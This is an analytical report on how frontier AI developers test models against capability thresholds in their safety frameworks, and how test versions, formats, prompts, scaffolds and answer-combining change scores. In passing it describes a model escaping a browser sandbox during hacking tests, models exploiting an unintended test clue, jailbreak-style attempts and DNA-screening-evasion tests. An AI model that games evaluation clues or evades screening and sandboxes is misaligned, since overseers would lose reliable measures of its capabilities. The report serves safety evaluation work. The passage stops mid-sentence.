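# Inconsistent evaluation settings across AI developers and the credibility of capability thresholds

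## How a test result is meant to trigger safeguards

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, publish *safety frameworks*, which are policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. A safety framework describes abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. It pairs each ability with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run. Safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users. For example, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the overhead of its newest monitoring was roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Developers therefore hold back the strongest safeguards until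 a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous capability described in the framework, and they run tests to find out whether it has.

Each developer chooses its own tests and how to run them. One may let a model try a task once, while another may give it ten tries and a set of hacking tools. The same model could score very differently at the two companies, and one might then apply safeguards that the other would not.

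The three best-known safety frameworks come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the wording of version 2 to a new model that September.

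### The chain from threat model to safeguard

Developers who promise safeguards start with a *threat model*, an account of who could do harm with an AI system and how. OpenAI's threat model for biology involves people outside any government who have some basic technical training and want to carry out an attack with an already known agent. Developers then derive the capability threshold from the threat model. Google explains this step most explicitly. Its staff trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then define the threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for those paths.

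No developer can check directly whether a beginner with a chatbot could build and release a weapon, so developers test something close to it. OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and has domain experts write questions about them, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools itself, for example to order precursor materials online. Because these tests are proxies, a model might answer every question about a procedure and still fail to guide a beginner through six months of lab work, or it might miss many questions and still supply the one piece of advice the beginner lacked.

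The developer sets an *indicator score* in advance, which is a test result that means the model may be near or past the capability threshold. OpenAI calls this an "indicative threshold" and Google calls it an "alert threshold". Google sets its alert thresholds to be reached early, so that a model doesn't reach the capability threshold unnoticed between two rounds of assessment. Its alert thresholds can also draw on expert assessments as well as test results. Anthropic sets no such scores in its policy. It says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive, and relies instead on a written argument about risk that draws on whatever tests its staff consider informative.

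At OpenAI, the scores then go in a Capabilities Report to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The committee can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert attempts to misuse the model, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. It also weighs how sound the tests were, so the score alone does not settle the outcome. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

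The last step is applying safeguards, and the threshold a model reaches determines when they are required. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each domain, *High* and *Critical*. At *High*, it must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At *Critical*, it also needs them during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

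Testing errors are more likely to be caught when they overstate a model's capability than when they understate it. An overstated score triggers a closer look by experts, and somebody will probably notice the error. An understated score stays below the indicator, so the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can investigate further, but a low score gives it little reason to. The details of testing deserve so much attention mainly because a weak test can miss a capability without anyone noticing.

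### A worked case: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI went through this whole sequence publicly in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. It had placed earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than the High level for cyberattack. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The tests were only days old and OpenAI called them preliminary, but it immediately tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

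OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firmer finding on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A model can also get a perfect score because the answers were in its training data, so OpenAI's staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported (zero-days).

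Neither result matches the wording of the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. Twenty flaws in one piece of browser software fall short of that. Experts gathered further evidence by testing Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. In the operating system, it chained several flaws together to go from ordinary user access to full control. OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra met the threshold.

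OpenAI released Astra with safeguards two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes these safeguards, which include stricter isolation during development and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. The company had also trained Astra to refuse more often. In OpenAI's test on a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

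OpenAI states in a note beside the V8 results that the scores reflect Astra with Daybreak Blue access, an arrangement for advanced defensive security work, and not the configuration that ordinary customers get. Testing the customers' version would presumably have produced more refusals and lower scores from the same underlying model.

### What can change a score when the model stays the same

Suppose a developer tests how well a model finds security flaws by giving it 100 small programs, each with one hidden flaw. In one run, the model reads each program as plain text, thinks briefly and answers once. It finds 25 flaws. In another run, the model can execute the programs, read the error messages, keep notes and work through hundreds of steps, and it gets five attempts at each program. This time it finds 60 flaws, without having been retrained between the runs.

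The two runs differ only in their *evaluation settings*: the version of the test, the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the amount of thinking allowed, the tools, and the variant of the model. A *scaffold* is the software that lets the model run programs, keep notes and act over many steps. *Elicitation* means raising the score from 25 towards the most the model can achieve, by improving the scaffold, rewording the prompt or removing the model's habit of refusing. A score that understates the model's capability, as the 25 does, is a case of *under-elicitation*. If the developer had set its indicator score at 50, the 25 would have failed to trigger safeguards.

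The public learns of such results through a *model report*, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards, usually called a system card or model card. A report could give this model's score as either 25% or 60% and be truthful. Developers can also change a report after the model's release. On 22 September, less than three weeks after launch, OpenAI (2026) noted in GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model behaves as intended). It put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

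### Where the three developers draw the line

Developers' thresholds overlap but differ, which makes differences in evaluation settings matter more. The table shows how the thresholds differ in the three domains that the frameworks have most in common.

| Domain | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | *Non-novel weapons:* significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential. *Novel weapons:* the model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. | *High:* meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. *Critical:* an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat with the model's help, or the model can complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat with no human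 involved. | *Uplift level 1:* help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. |
| Cyberattack | No threshold in the table. | *High:* removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or invents and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal. | *Uplift level 1:* enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
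| Automated AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. | *High:* like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline. *Critical:* a superhuman research agent, or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | *Acceleration level 1:* use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. *Automation level 1:* the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost. |

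The biological thresholds depend on how much more a person can do with the model than without it, so the result depends on which other tools the person is assumed to have. OpenAI's baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, which include textbooks and search engines but no modern chatbot. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons considers what a team would otherwise need, and a footnote gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose that 5% of some group would succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 15% with the models of 2023 and 25% with a new model. The new model then adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 baseline and 10 over the 2023 baseline.

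The two baselines don't directly conflict because they belong to different thresholds. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices and known agents, while Anthropic's concerns well-funded teams and new agents. Anthropic names no baseline year for the threshold closest to OpenAI's. Both baselines are fixed, so they capture improvements that accumulate across models. If developers compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, a long series of small improvements could eventually enable novices to make a weapon without any single model appearing to add much.

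The developers' thresholds also concern different actors. OpenAI's High level concerns "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's example for non-novel weapons is someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree. For novel weapons, Anthropic describes a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Google refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which might include both the graduate and a smaller version of that programme. A study that recruits biology undergraduates would be directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons but would provide little evidence about its threshold for novel ones.

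The contrast is starker for cyberattack, because none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns hacking. They cover non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy therefore doesn't specify what hacking score would oblige Anthropic to act, and a result like Astra's would trigger none of its thresholds. This doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores cyber risk. The company says that the policy is not comprehensive and that it addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

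OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model does, such as automating an operation or finding a flaw, while Google defines its own by the additional expected harm that results. To judge whether a test score means a model has reached Google's threshold, an assessor has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how well defences would hold and how much damage would follow. OpenAI did some of this reasoning beforehand, when it chose the wording of its thresholds.

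The thresholds for AI research can be compared roughly in numbers. Anthropic explains its doubled rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical level requires a generational improvement, such as the one from its model o1 to its model o3, in a fifth of the time, with that pace sustained for several months. Under Anthropic's illustrative baseline, five times the speed would bring a roughly 59,000-fold gain (9⁵) in a year. A company whose progress tripled in speed would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's speed condition, although it might first meet OpenAI's alternative condition, a superhuman research agent.

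The baselines differ here as well. OpenAI compares the pace of progress with 2024. Anthropic compares it both with the rate the company would expect and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold remains uncrossed if other factors slow research down by as much as AI tools speed it up. Google requires "substantial" acceleration over historical rates but gives no multiple. Its automation level refers to the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI, which could mean one team or every team.

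Developers differ in their safeguards as well as their thresholds. For a model that gives dangerous help with biological weapons, Google recommends security against theft slightly above the second of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need something like the fourth level, but it does not commit itself to following that recommendation. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biology, the company's policy is to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

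### How hard each developer promises to test

A threshold's usefulness depends on how thoroughly developers test whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI has the most specific standard of the three. It intends its evaluations to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could extract from the model. It therefore calls for testing with the most capable system configuration on offer, a variant of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, testers should also retrain the model, because outsiders could do the same. OpenAI also concedes that attackers will keep improving their methods after the test, so it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

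Google's commitment is less detailed. Its testers "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" ("inference compute" is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer). They aim to assess the systems that people will probably build around the model, not just the model alone. Google decides what counts as appropriate. It says testers should be cautious because other people may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous capabilities than the company puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder at that than Google does. For those thresholds, it may consider how much its models speed up its own researchers, in addition to test scores.

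That exception is reasonable, and it narrows the problem. All three developers define at least part of their AI research threshold by what happens inside the company. A doubling of progress would be visible there whatever prompt or scaffold was used in testing, though staff may still disagree about its cause. Evaluation settings matter most for weapons and cyberattacks, because the people who would do the harm are outsiders. The developer cannot watch them practise, so it has to estimate what they could do from an artificial test.

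Anthropic's current policy contains no comparable standard. It commits the company to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to sharing what it finds. It does not mention scaffolds, attempts, computing budgets or model variants that do not refuse. Earlier versions were more exact, according to the policy's change log. The original 2023 policy specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, on the grounds that specific methods go out of date as research advances. The rewritten 2026 policy dropped that requirement from its main text. Anthropic may well test as hard as it did before, but its policy no longer sets a specific standard that outsiders can hold it to.

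Even OpenAI's standard doesn't specify the number of attempts, a limit on thinking time or a way to establish which scaffold is the best available. Two teams could follow it in good faith, pick different scaffolds and report different scores. Both standards concern how strong a test should be, and neither developer commits to testing in the same way as other developers. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge such assessments.

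### Comparable results and adequate tests

People often conflate two complaints about evaluation settings. One is that results are not *comparable*, so OpenAI's and Google's scores for the same ability may not show which model is more dangerous. The other is that a developer's testing is not *adequate*, so a model could have the capability described in that developer's own threshold without the test revealing it. The promised safeguards depend most directly on adequacy.

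Two developers' tests can both be adequate even when their results are not comparable. Suppose developers A and B share a capability threshold and use the same test, but A has an excellent scaffold and B has a plain one. A model that had just reached the threshold would score 80 at A and 40 at B, so A sets its indicator score at 60 and B sets its own at 30. A new model approaching the threshold then scores 65 at A and 33 at B. Anyone comparing the two scores would think they described different models, but each score exceeds that developer's indicator score, so both developers get the warning they should.

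A common standard can make matters worse if it settles on weak settings. If A adopts B's plain scaffold for consistency and both companies use 60 as their indicator score, the new model scores 33 at both, so their results agree. But a model at the threshold would score only 40, and neither company would trigger its safeguards.

Whether a test is adequate depends on how a model's score under the developer's settings, *s*, relates to the developer's indicator score, *t*. The test is adequate if every model that has the capability in the threshold scores at or above *t*. Comparability concerns only how one developer's *s* relates to another's. A developer can make up for modest elicitation by setting *t* low, but this causes more false alarms, and if *t* were zero, every model would reach it. Google's early alert thresholds work on this principle, and Anthropic's old sixfold buffer was an attempt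 to do the same.

In practice, setting the low indicator score correctly is harder than the example suggests. B has to know that a dangerous model would score 40 with a plain scaffold, and the obvious way to find out is to test some models with an excellent scaffold. A developer that has never tried hard to elicit a capability does not know how far its results fall short, so it cannot correct for the shortfall. OpenAI's description of its results as a lower bound discloses the direction of the error but not its size.

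Whether a test is adequate also depends on the threshold. A test that reliably detects a fivefold acceleration of AI research might miss a doubling, so it would be good enough for OpenAI's Critical level but not sensitive enough for Anthropic's threshold. The two companies would therefore still reach different decisions if they ran identical tests under identical settings.

Comparability still has some importance of its own, because customers, governments and researchers want to rank models, and developers may consider rivals' models when deciding how strong their safeguards must be. It also matters within a single company. B's indicator score of 30 is right for one test with one scaffold. If B's engineers later switch to a harder edition of the test and keep the 30, a model at the threshold might score only 25, and B's testing would no longer be adequate even though nobody had decided to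 lower the standard.

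## Different versions of the same test

Two developers that report results on the same test may have used different questions, answer formats, grading rules or groups of human experts for comparison, and readers can't tell this from the test's name.

The best-documented case is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions, which often include an image, ask the model to troubleshoot problems in a virology laboratory. The VCT is among the three biology tests that developers use most, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The test is hard, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

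Developers were already using several versions in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed the tests used for each company's flagship model. Anthropic used the version with images, Google used one with a single right answer per question, and Elon Musk's xAI used only the questions without images.

### A gain that the easier format missed

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the VCT result in OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model, as part of an audit of three developers' reports. OpenAI had used the single-answer format, in which the model picks the one correct option. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1.

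SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring an established standard.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been *saturated*, meaning that both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. That score can be well below 100% if the remaining questions are flawed or far too hard for either model.

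Partial knowledge could also explain the result. Suppose a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 81% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right 35% of the time (0.81⁵). At 85% accuracy per statement, that rises to 44%. A four-point improvement on individual statements therefore becomes a nine-point gain in the pick-all format. In a single-answer test of about 300 questions, chance could easily cancel a four-point difference. Real errors are probably not independent, but the pick-all format would still magnify small gains.

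The format may not explain the whole discrepancy, because OpenAI used an early edition of the test with slightly different questions and SecureBio ran the later comparison itself. But SecureBio tested both models the same way, so its nine-point gap is better evidence of how o3 and o1 compare than OpenAI's tie.

The tie could mislead a developer that judges each new model against the last one. If its staff had decided that o1 was below a capability threshold, they might take the equal scores as evidence that o3 was too, and see no reason to look more closely. But in the harder format, o3 answered a quarter more questions correctly than o1. A developer with a fixed indicator score would be less likely to make this mistake, as long as the indicator came from the same format. OpenAI now uses an indicator of 31% for the pick-all version, which both o1 and o3 would have exceeded.

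Mixing formats can also make a model look more capable than it is. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had answered the pick-all version and Gemini the single-answer version. This difference favors Gemini, and nobody can say by how much without retesting the model on the pick-all version.

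### How much of a score is guessing

Single-answer scores are higher partly because a model can guess. Imagine a test with four options per question, one of them correct. A model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With *m* options, its average score *s* will be

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*s* − 1/*m*)/(1 − 1/*m*).

A model that scores 59% on the four-option test can answer about 45% of the questions without guessing, since (0.59 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.45. The other 14 points come from lucky guesses. If the same model had to pick all the correct statements out of four, it would guess among 16 combinations and score about 49%.

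The formula works only if a model guesses at random among all four options on every question it can't answer. But models can often rule out some of the options, which makes their guesses better. If a model could always eliminate two of the four, half its guesses would be correct, and a score of 59% would mean that it could answer only 18% of the questions without guessing.

No correction of this kind could have revealed o3's advantage over o1. Both models scored 59%, so a formula that starts from the score gives them the same estimate.

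### Multiple choice and open questions

Developers can remove the answer options altogether. FutureHouse, a research organisation, wrote the multiple-choice test ProtocolQA by introducing serious errors into common published laboratory protocols. The model reads a description of the failed result and has to choose how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model has to write a short answer instead. Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for explaining this change clearly in its o3 report.

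OpenAI also measured human performance again, giving the open-ended version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company set its indicator score at 54%, the level of the 80th-percentile expert. Astra scored 41.4%.

xAI kept the multiple-choice version. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model scores 79%, the same as the human baseline. Going by the scores alone, Grok 4.20 knows nearly twice as much about laboratory protocols as Astra, a model that OpenAI released five months later and calls its most capable yet. The formats are a far more plausible explanation. They also lead to different verdicts, with one model at the human level and the other below the expert mark.

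The open-ended version is closer to the real threat than the multiple-choice version, because a novice whose experiment has failed doesn't have a list of four possible reasons to choose from. But it adds a source of error, because someone has to decide whether a freely worded answer is good enough, and a strict grader will give lower scores than a lenient one.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the effect of format directly, in a study mainly about scaffolds. Five models answered the same 220 items both as multiple choice and as open questions. The scores moved in different directions:

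| What the items measure | Multiple choice | Open questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting the urge to agree with the user (sycophancy) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format even changed which model came first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did best in multiple choice, with 57% against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus did best on the open questions, with 75% against 60%. So adding a fixed number of points to one format's scores would not convert them into the other's.

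These gaps include a difference in grading, because software read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice runs while another AI model judged the open answers. Three of the open general-knowledge questions also still referred to options the model could no longer see, and excluding them reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the runs without a scaffold.

The study measured safety behaviour, with general knowledge as a control, and did not test knowledge of weapons. Gringras says it is unclear whether tests of weapons knowledge would be equally sensitive to format. The general-knowledge test is the closest to ProtocolQA, and every model did worse on it without the answer options. That supports the view that OpenAI's rewrite made ProtocolQA harder, but it can't show how many points Astra lost as a result.

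### Questions, grading and human baselines in 2026

Developers still report results from different versions of a test under the same name. Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, describes its first model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It used a newer edition of the VCT with 279 questions, but tested Beam only on the 107 that need no image. Reflection warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the full test.

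SecureBio also offers a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic ran a version of it on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and counted the pathogens for which the model's designs evaded screening. Reflection instead had three AI models score each of Beam's attempts between zero and one, and averaged the scores.

| Test | Developer and model | Version | Score | Compared with |
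|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 322 questions, some with images; pick all correct statements | 55.8% | 31%, roughly the 80th-percentile expert |
| VCT | Reflection, Beam | 107 text-only questions from a newer edition; pick all correct statements | 52% | 21.1%, experts on the text-only questions |
| ProtocolQA | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 108 open questions | 41.4% | 54%, the 80th-percentile expert |
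| ProtocolQA | xAI, Grok 4.20 | Multiple choice | 79% | 79%, human baseline |
| DNA screening evasion | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Number of pathogens with a viable design that evades at least one screening method | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10, the mark for "low concern" |
| DNA screening evasion | Reflection, Beam | Average mark from three AI graders on ten sequences | 27.9% | 46.2%, the best of 13 models |

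The difference of about four points between the two VCT scores has no clear meaning. Leaving out the image questions may raise the score of a model that reads images badly, and a model's ability to read images can change quickly. On a separate test of interpreting scientific figures, xAI reports that scores rose from 29% for Grok 4 to 66% for Grok 4.20, mainly because of training on images. A text-only test would miss most of that improvement. Reflection's ranking of 13 models is more informative than a comparison with Astra, because Reflection asked all 13 the same 107 questions.

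The screening results are even harder to compare. An average mark of 27.9% could come from a few excellent designs or many mediocre ones, so readers cannot convert it into a count of pathogens. Anthropic doubts that small differences on this test reflect differences in real-world success.

Minor grading rules can also change scores. Reflection found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the grading software treat valid answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before grading. A developer that hadn't noticed would have reported lower scores for those models.

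How refusals are graded has a larger effect. Reflection counts any VCT response that doesn't match the answer key as wrong, including a refusal. OpenAI reports a raw score and a second score that counts refusals as correct, as an upper limit on what the model might know. Counting refusals as correct raises Astra's score from 55.8% to 63.1% on the VCT, and from 63.3% to 90% on a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. The indicator score for the laboratory set is 80%, so the grading rule determines whether Astra exceeds it.

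Developers use different human baselines even for the same test. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI's threshold is 31%. A model that scored 25% would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference no longer affects the strongest models, since Mythos 5 and Astra both scored about 56%.

The mismatch in the Gemini comparison may have recurred with Grok 4.20. xAI describes the VCT as multiple choice and lists Grok's 54% beside a human score of 22%, but the experts earned that score in the pick-all format. Unless xAI also tested Grok in that format, the comparison overstates Grok's lead over the experts.

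Hacking tests have the same problem. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 had an "unguided" success rate of 53% on CyBench, a collection of hacking exercises, meaning that the model got no guidance on intermediate steps. The rate would probably be higher with guidance.

### Why developers change their tests

Developers often have good reasons for moving to another version, such as saturation. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses for its High biological threshold because recent models may have reached the top of their useful range. The pick-all version of the VCT may also be saturating. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 56% on it and the earlier Mythos Preview 57%, although Anthropic says that Mythos 5 advanced its capability frontier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that OpenAI model when tested without OpenAI's coding software.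 These similar scores from strong models resemble the tie between o3 and o1, but they don't prove that the test has reached its ceiling.

Models can also find clues that the developer didn't mean to give them. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that only one would, but some unfinished versions worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test, although the clue evidently did little to help the final model, which scored 0%.

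As with Astra's hacking tests, OpenAI wanted biology questions whose answers were not in the training data. It had scientists write out protocols they had used in their own laboratories and change several steps in any that came from a publication. The resulting 156 questions test practical knowledge.

Developers also change tests to match the threat more closely. This was one of OpenAI's reasons for rewriting ProtocolQA, and it also motivated three new tests for the Critical biological threshold. In one, the model must predict how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, using unpublished measurements from an academic laboratory. This task is closer to designing a new pathogen than a quiz about standard procedures is, though OpenAI acknowledges that the experiment is still less threatening than the problem it stands for.

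Even when a new version of a test is better, its scores can't be compared with scores on the old one. Developers can solve much of this problem by running older models on the new version. When Anthropic fixed some software errors in its biology tests in 2026, it also published corrected scores for Claude Opus 4.8, which differed very little from the originals. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new coronavirus test, and it scored 0.43, compared with 0.42 for Astra. OpenAI also reported results from the tests it was retiring one last time, alongside their replacements.

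## Prompts, worked examples and repeated attempts

Two developers can use the same edition of a test and get different scores, because each decides what goes into the prompt and how many answers the model may give.

### The prompt and its worked examples

A *five-shot* prompt shows the model five solved questions before the test question, and a *zero-shot* prompt shows none. Worked examples suited early language models, which could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. Such a model might be marked wrong on a question it could answer because it wrote a paragraph where the grading software required a letter. A few examples showed the model which format to use.

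Adding worked examples to a prompt could raise a model's score by several points. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) gives two GPT-4 scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. OpenAI reported 95.3% with ten examples, while Google measured 92.3% with one. Since different companies ran the two tests, the number of examples may not explain the whole gap.

Developers sometimes varied the number of worked examples in the prompt from test to test, even for a single model. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of a version of OLMo 2, an open language model, on nine capability tests. The prompts contained zero to 15 examples, and only three tests had a zero-shot score, meaning one obtained without examples. Dhar and colleagues want developers to always report a zero-shot score, so that models have at least one common baseline. Developers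 could still add results from other prompts.

Shot counts of this kind matter much less in 2026. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can follow a plain description of the format. OpenAI describes its question-and-answer biology tests for Astra without mentioning worked examples. Detailed instructions may even hold a model back. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes guidance that prompts written for earlier models are often "too prescriptive" for Anthropic's Fable 5.

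Examples still matter where the task is to learn from data. OpenAI and Anthropic both use tests from the company Dyno Therapeutics on AAV, a harmless virus that can carry genes into cells for therapy. The model has to predict how well altered versions of the virus's outer shell will assemble. OpenAI supplies 5,000 sequences with their measured results and asks for predictions on 1,100 others. Anthropic's version gives the model no measured results, so the two developers are testing nearly the same skill under something like 5,000-shot and zero-shot conditions, respectively.

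The verdicts also differ. Astra scored 0.528 on OpenAI's version, where a perfect ranking of the sequences scores 1, and fell short of the indicator score of 0.600. Claude Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's mark, which only requires a model to beat ESM-2, a publicly available protein model. ESM-2 scores 0.288 on OpenAI's version, so Astra would have passed by the same standard, though with the help of 5,000 examples.

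The rest of the prompt can also differ between models in one chart. For FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions, such as avoiding unrelated cleanup and excessive test files. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model, OpenAI says the text resembles part of what Astra receives in the company's coding software and that nobody optimised it for the test. Astra scored 64.5%, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 64.9%. OpenAI doesn't say what Astra would have scored without the extra text, which could have changed its score by more than the 0.4 points between the two models.

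Anthropic found that better prompts and scaffolds partly corrected Mythos 5.1's faults in biology, but that gaps in its knowledge and ideas remained "even with persistent effort". This is some evidence against under-elicitation, because a weakness that persists across many prompts is more likely to come from the model than from the test.

### Combining several answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A tester who collects several answers has to turn them into one result. In a *majority vote*, the tester grades only the most common answer. In *best-of-n*, a judge, such as another model or a program, scores n answers, and the tester grades only the top-scoring one. *Pass@k* counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, while *pass@1* is the success rate of a single attempt.

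A best-of-n score can never exceed pass@n, and the two are equal only if the judge picks a right answer whenever there is one. If the judge chooses at random, the expected score is the same as pass@1. Google's AlphaCode 2 shows how well the method can work with a good judge. A version of Gemini Pro wrote a very large number of candidate programs for each competition problem, and software filtered and grouped them before another version of Gemini Pro chose the most promising. According to *Gemini*, the system solved 43% of 77 problems, compared with 25% for its predecessor. Anthropic has admitted that some of its dangerous-capability tests did not use best-of-n.

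A majority vote needs no judge, but it works only if the model's errors are scattered. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers. With enough answers, the vote will nearly always be right. If the model instead gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, collecting more answers makes the vote more likely to be wrong, until it nearly always is. In both cases, pass@k approaches 100% as the number of answers grows.

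Extra votes raise scores on some tests but not on others. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), increasing the budget for majority voting from 250,000 to 5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) raised the score on the February 2026 HMMT mathematics competition from 70.8% to 76.3%. On AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, the score stayed at 90%.

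The best-known dispute over combined answers began in December 2023, when Google launched Gemini Ultra. Google advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. It called Gemini the first model to outperform human experts, who score 89.8%. On its page for the model, Google compared Gemini's score with GPT-4's 86.4% and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed.

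They differed a lot. GPT-4 had seen five worked examples. Gemini had written out 32 chains of reasoning for each question, and if enough of them agreed, their answer counted. If they didn't, Gemini fell back on the single answer it considered most likely. Google's staff had tuned the required level of agreement on a separate set of questions. The technical report gives both models' scores under both methods:

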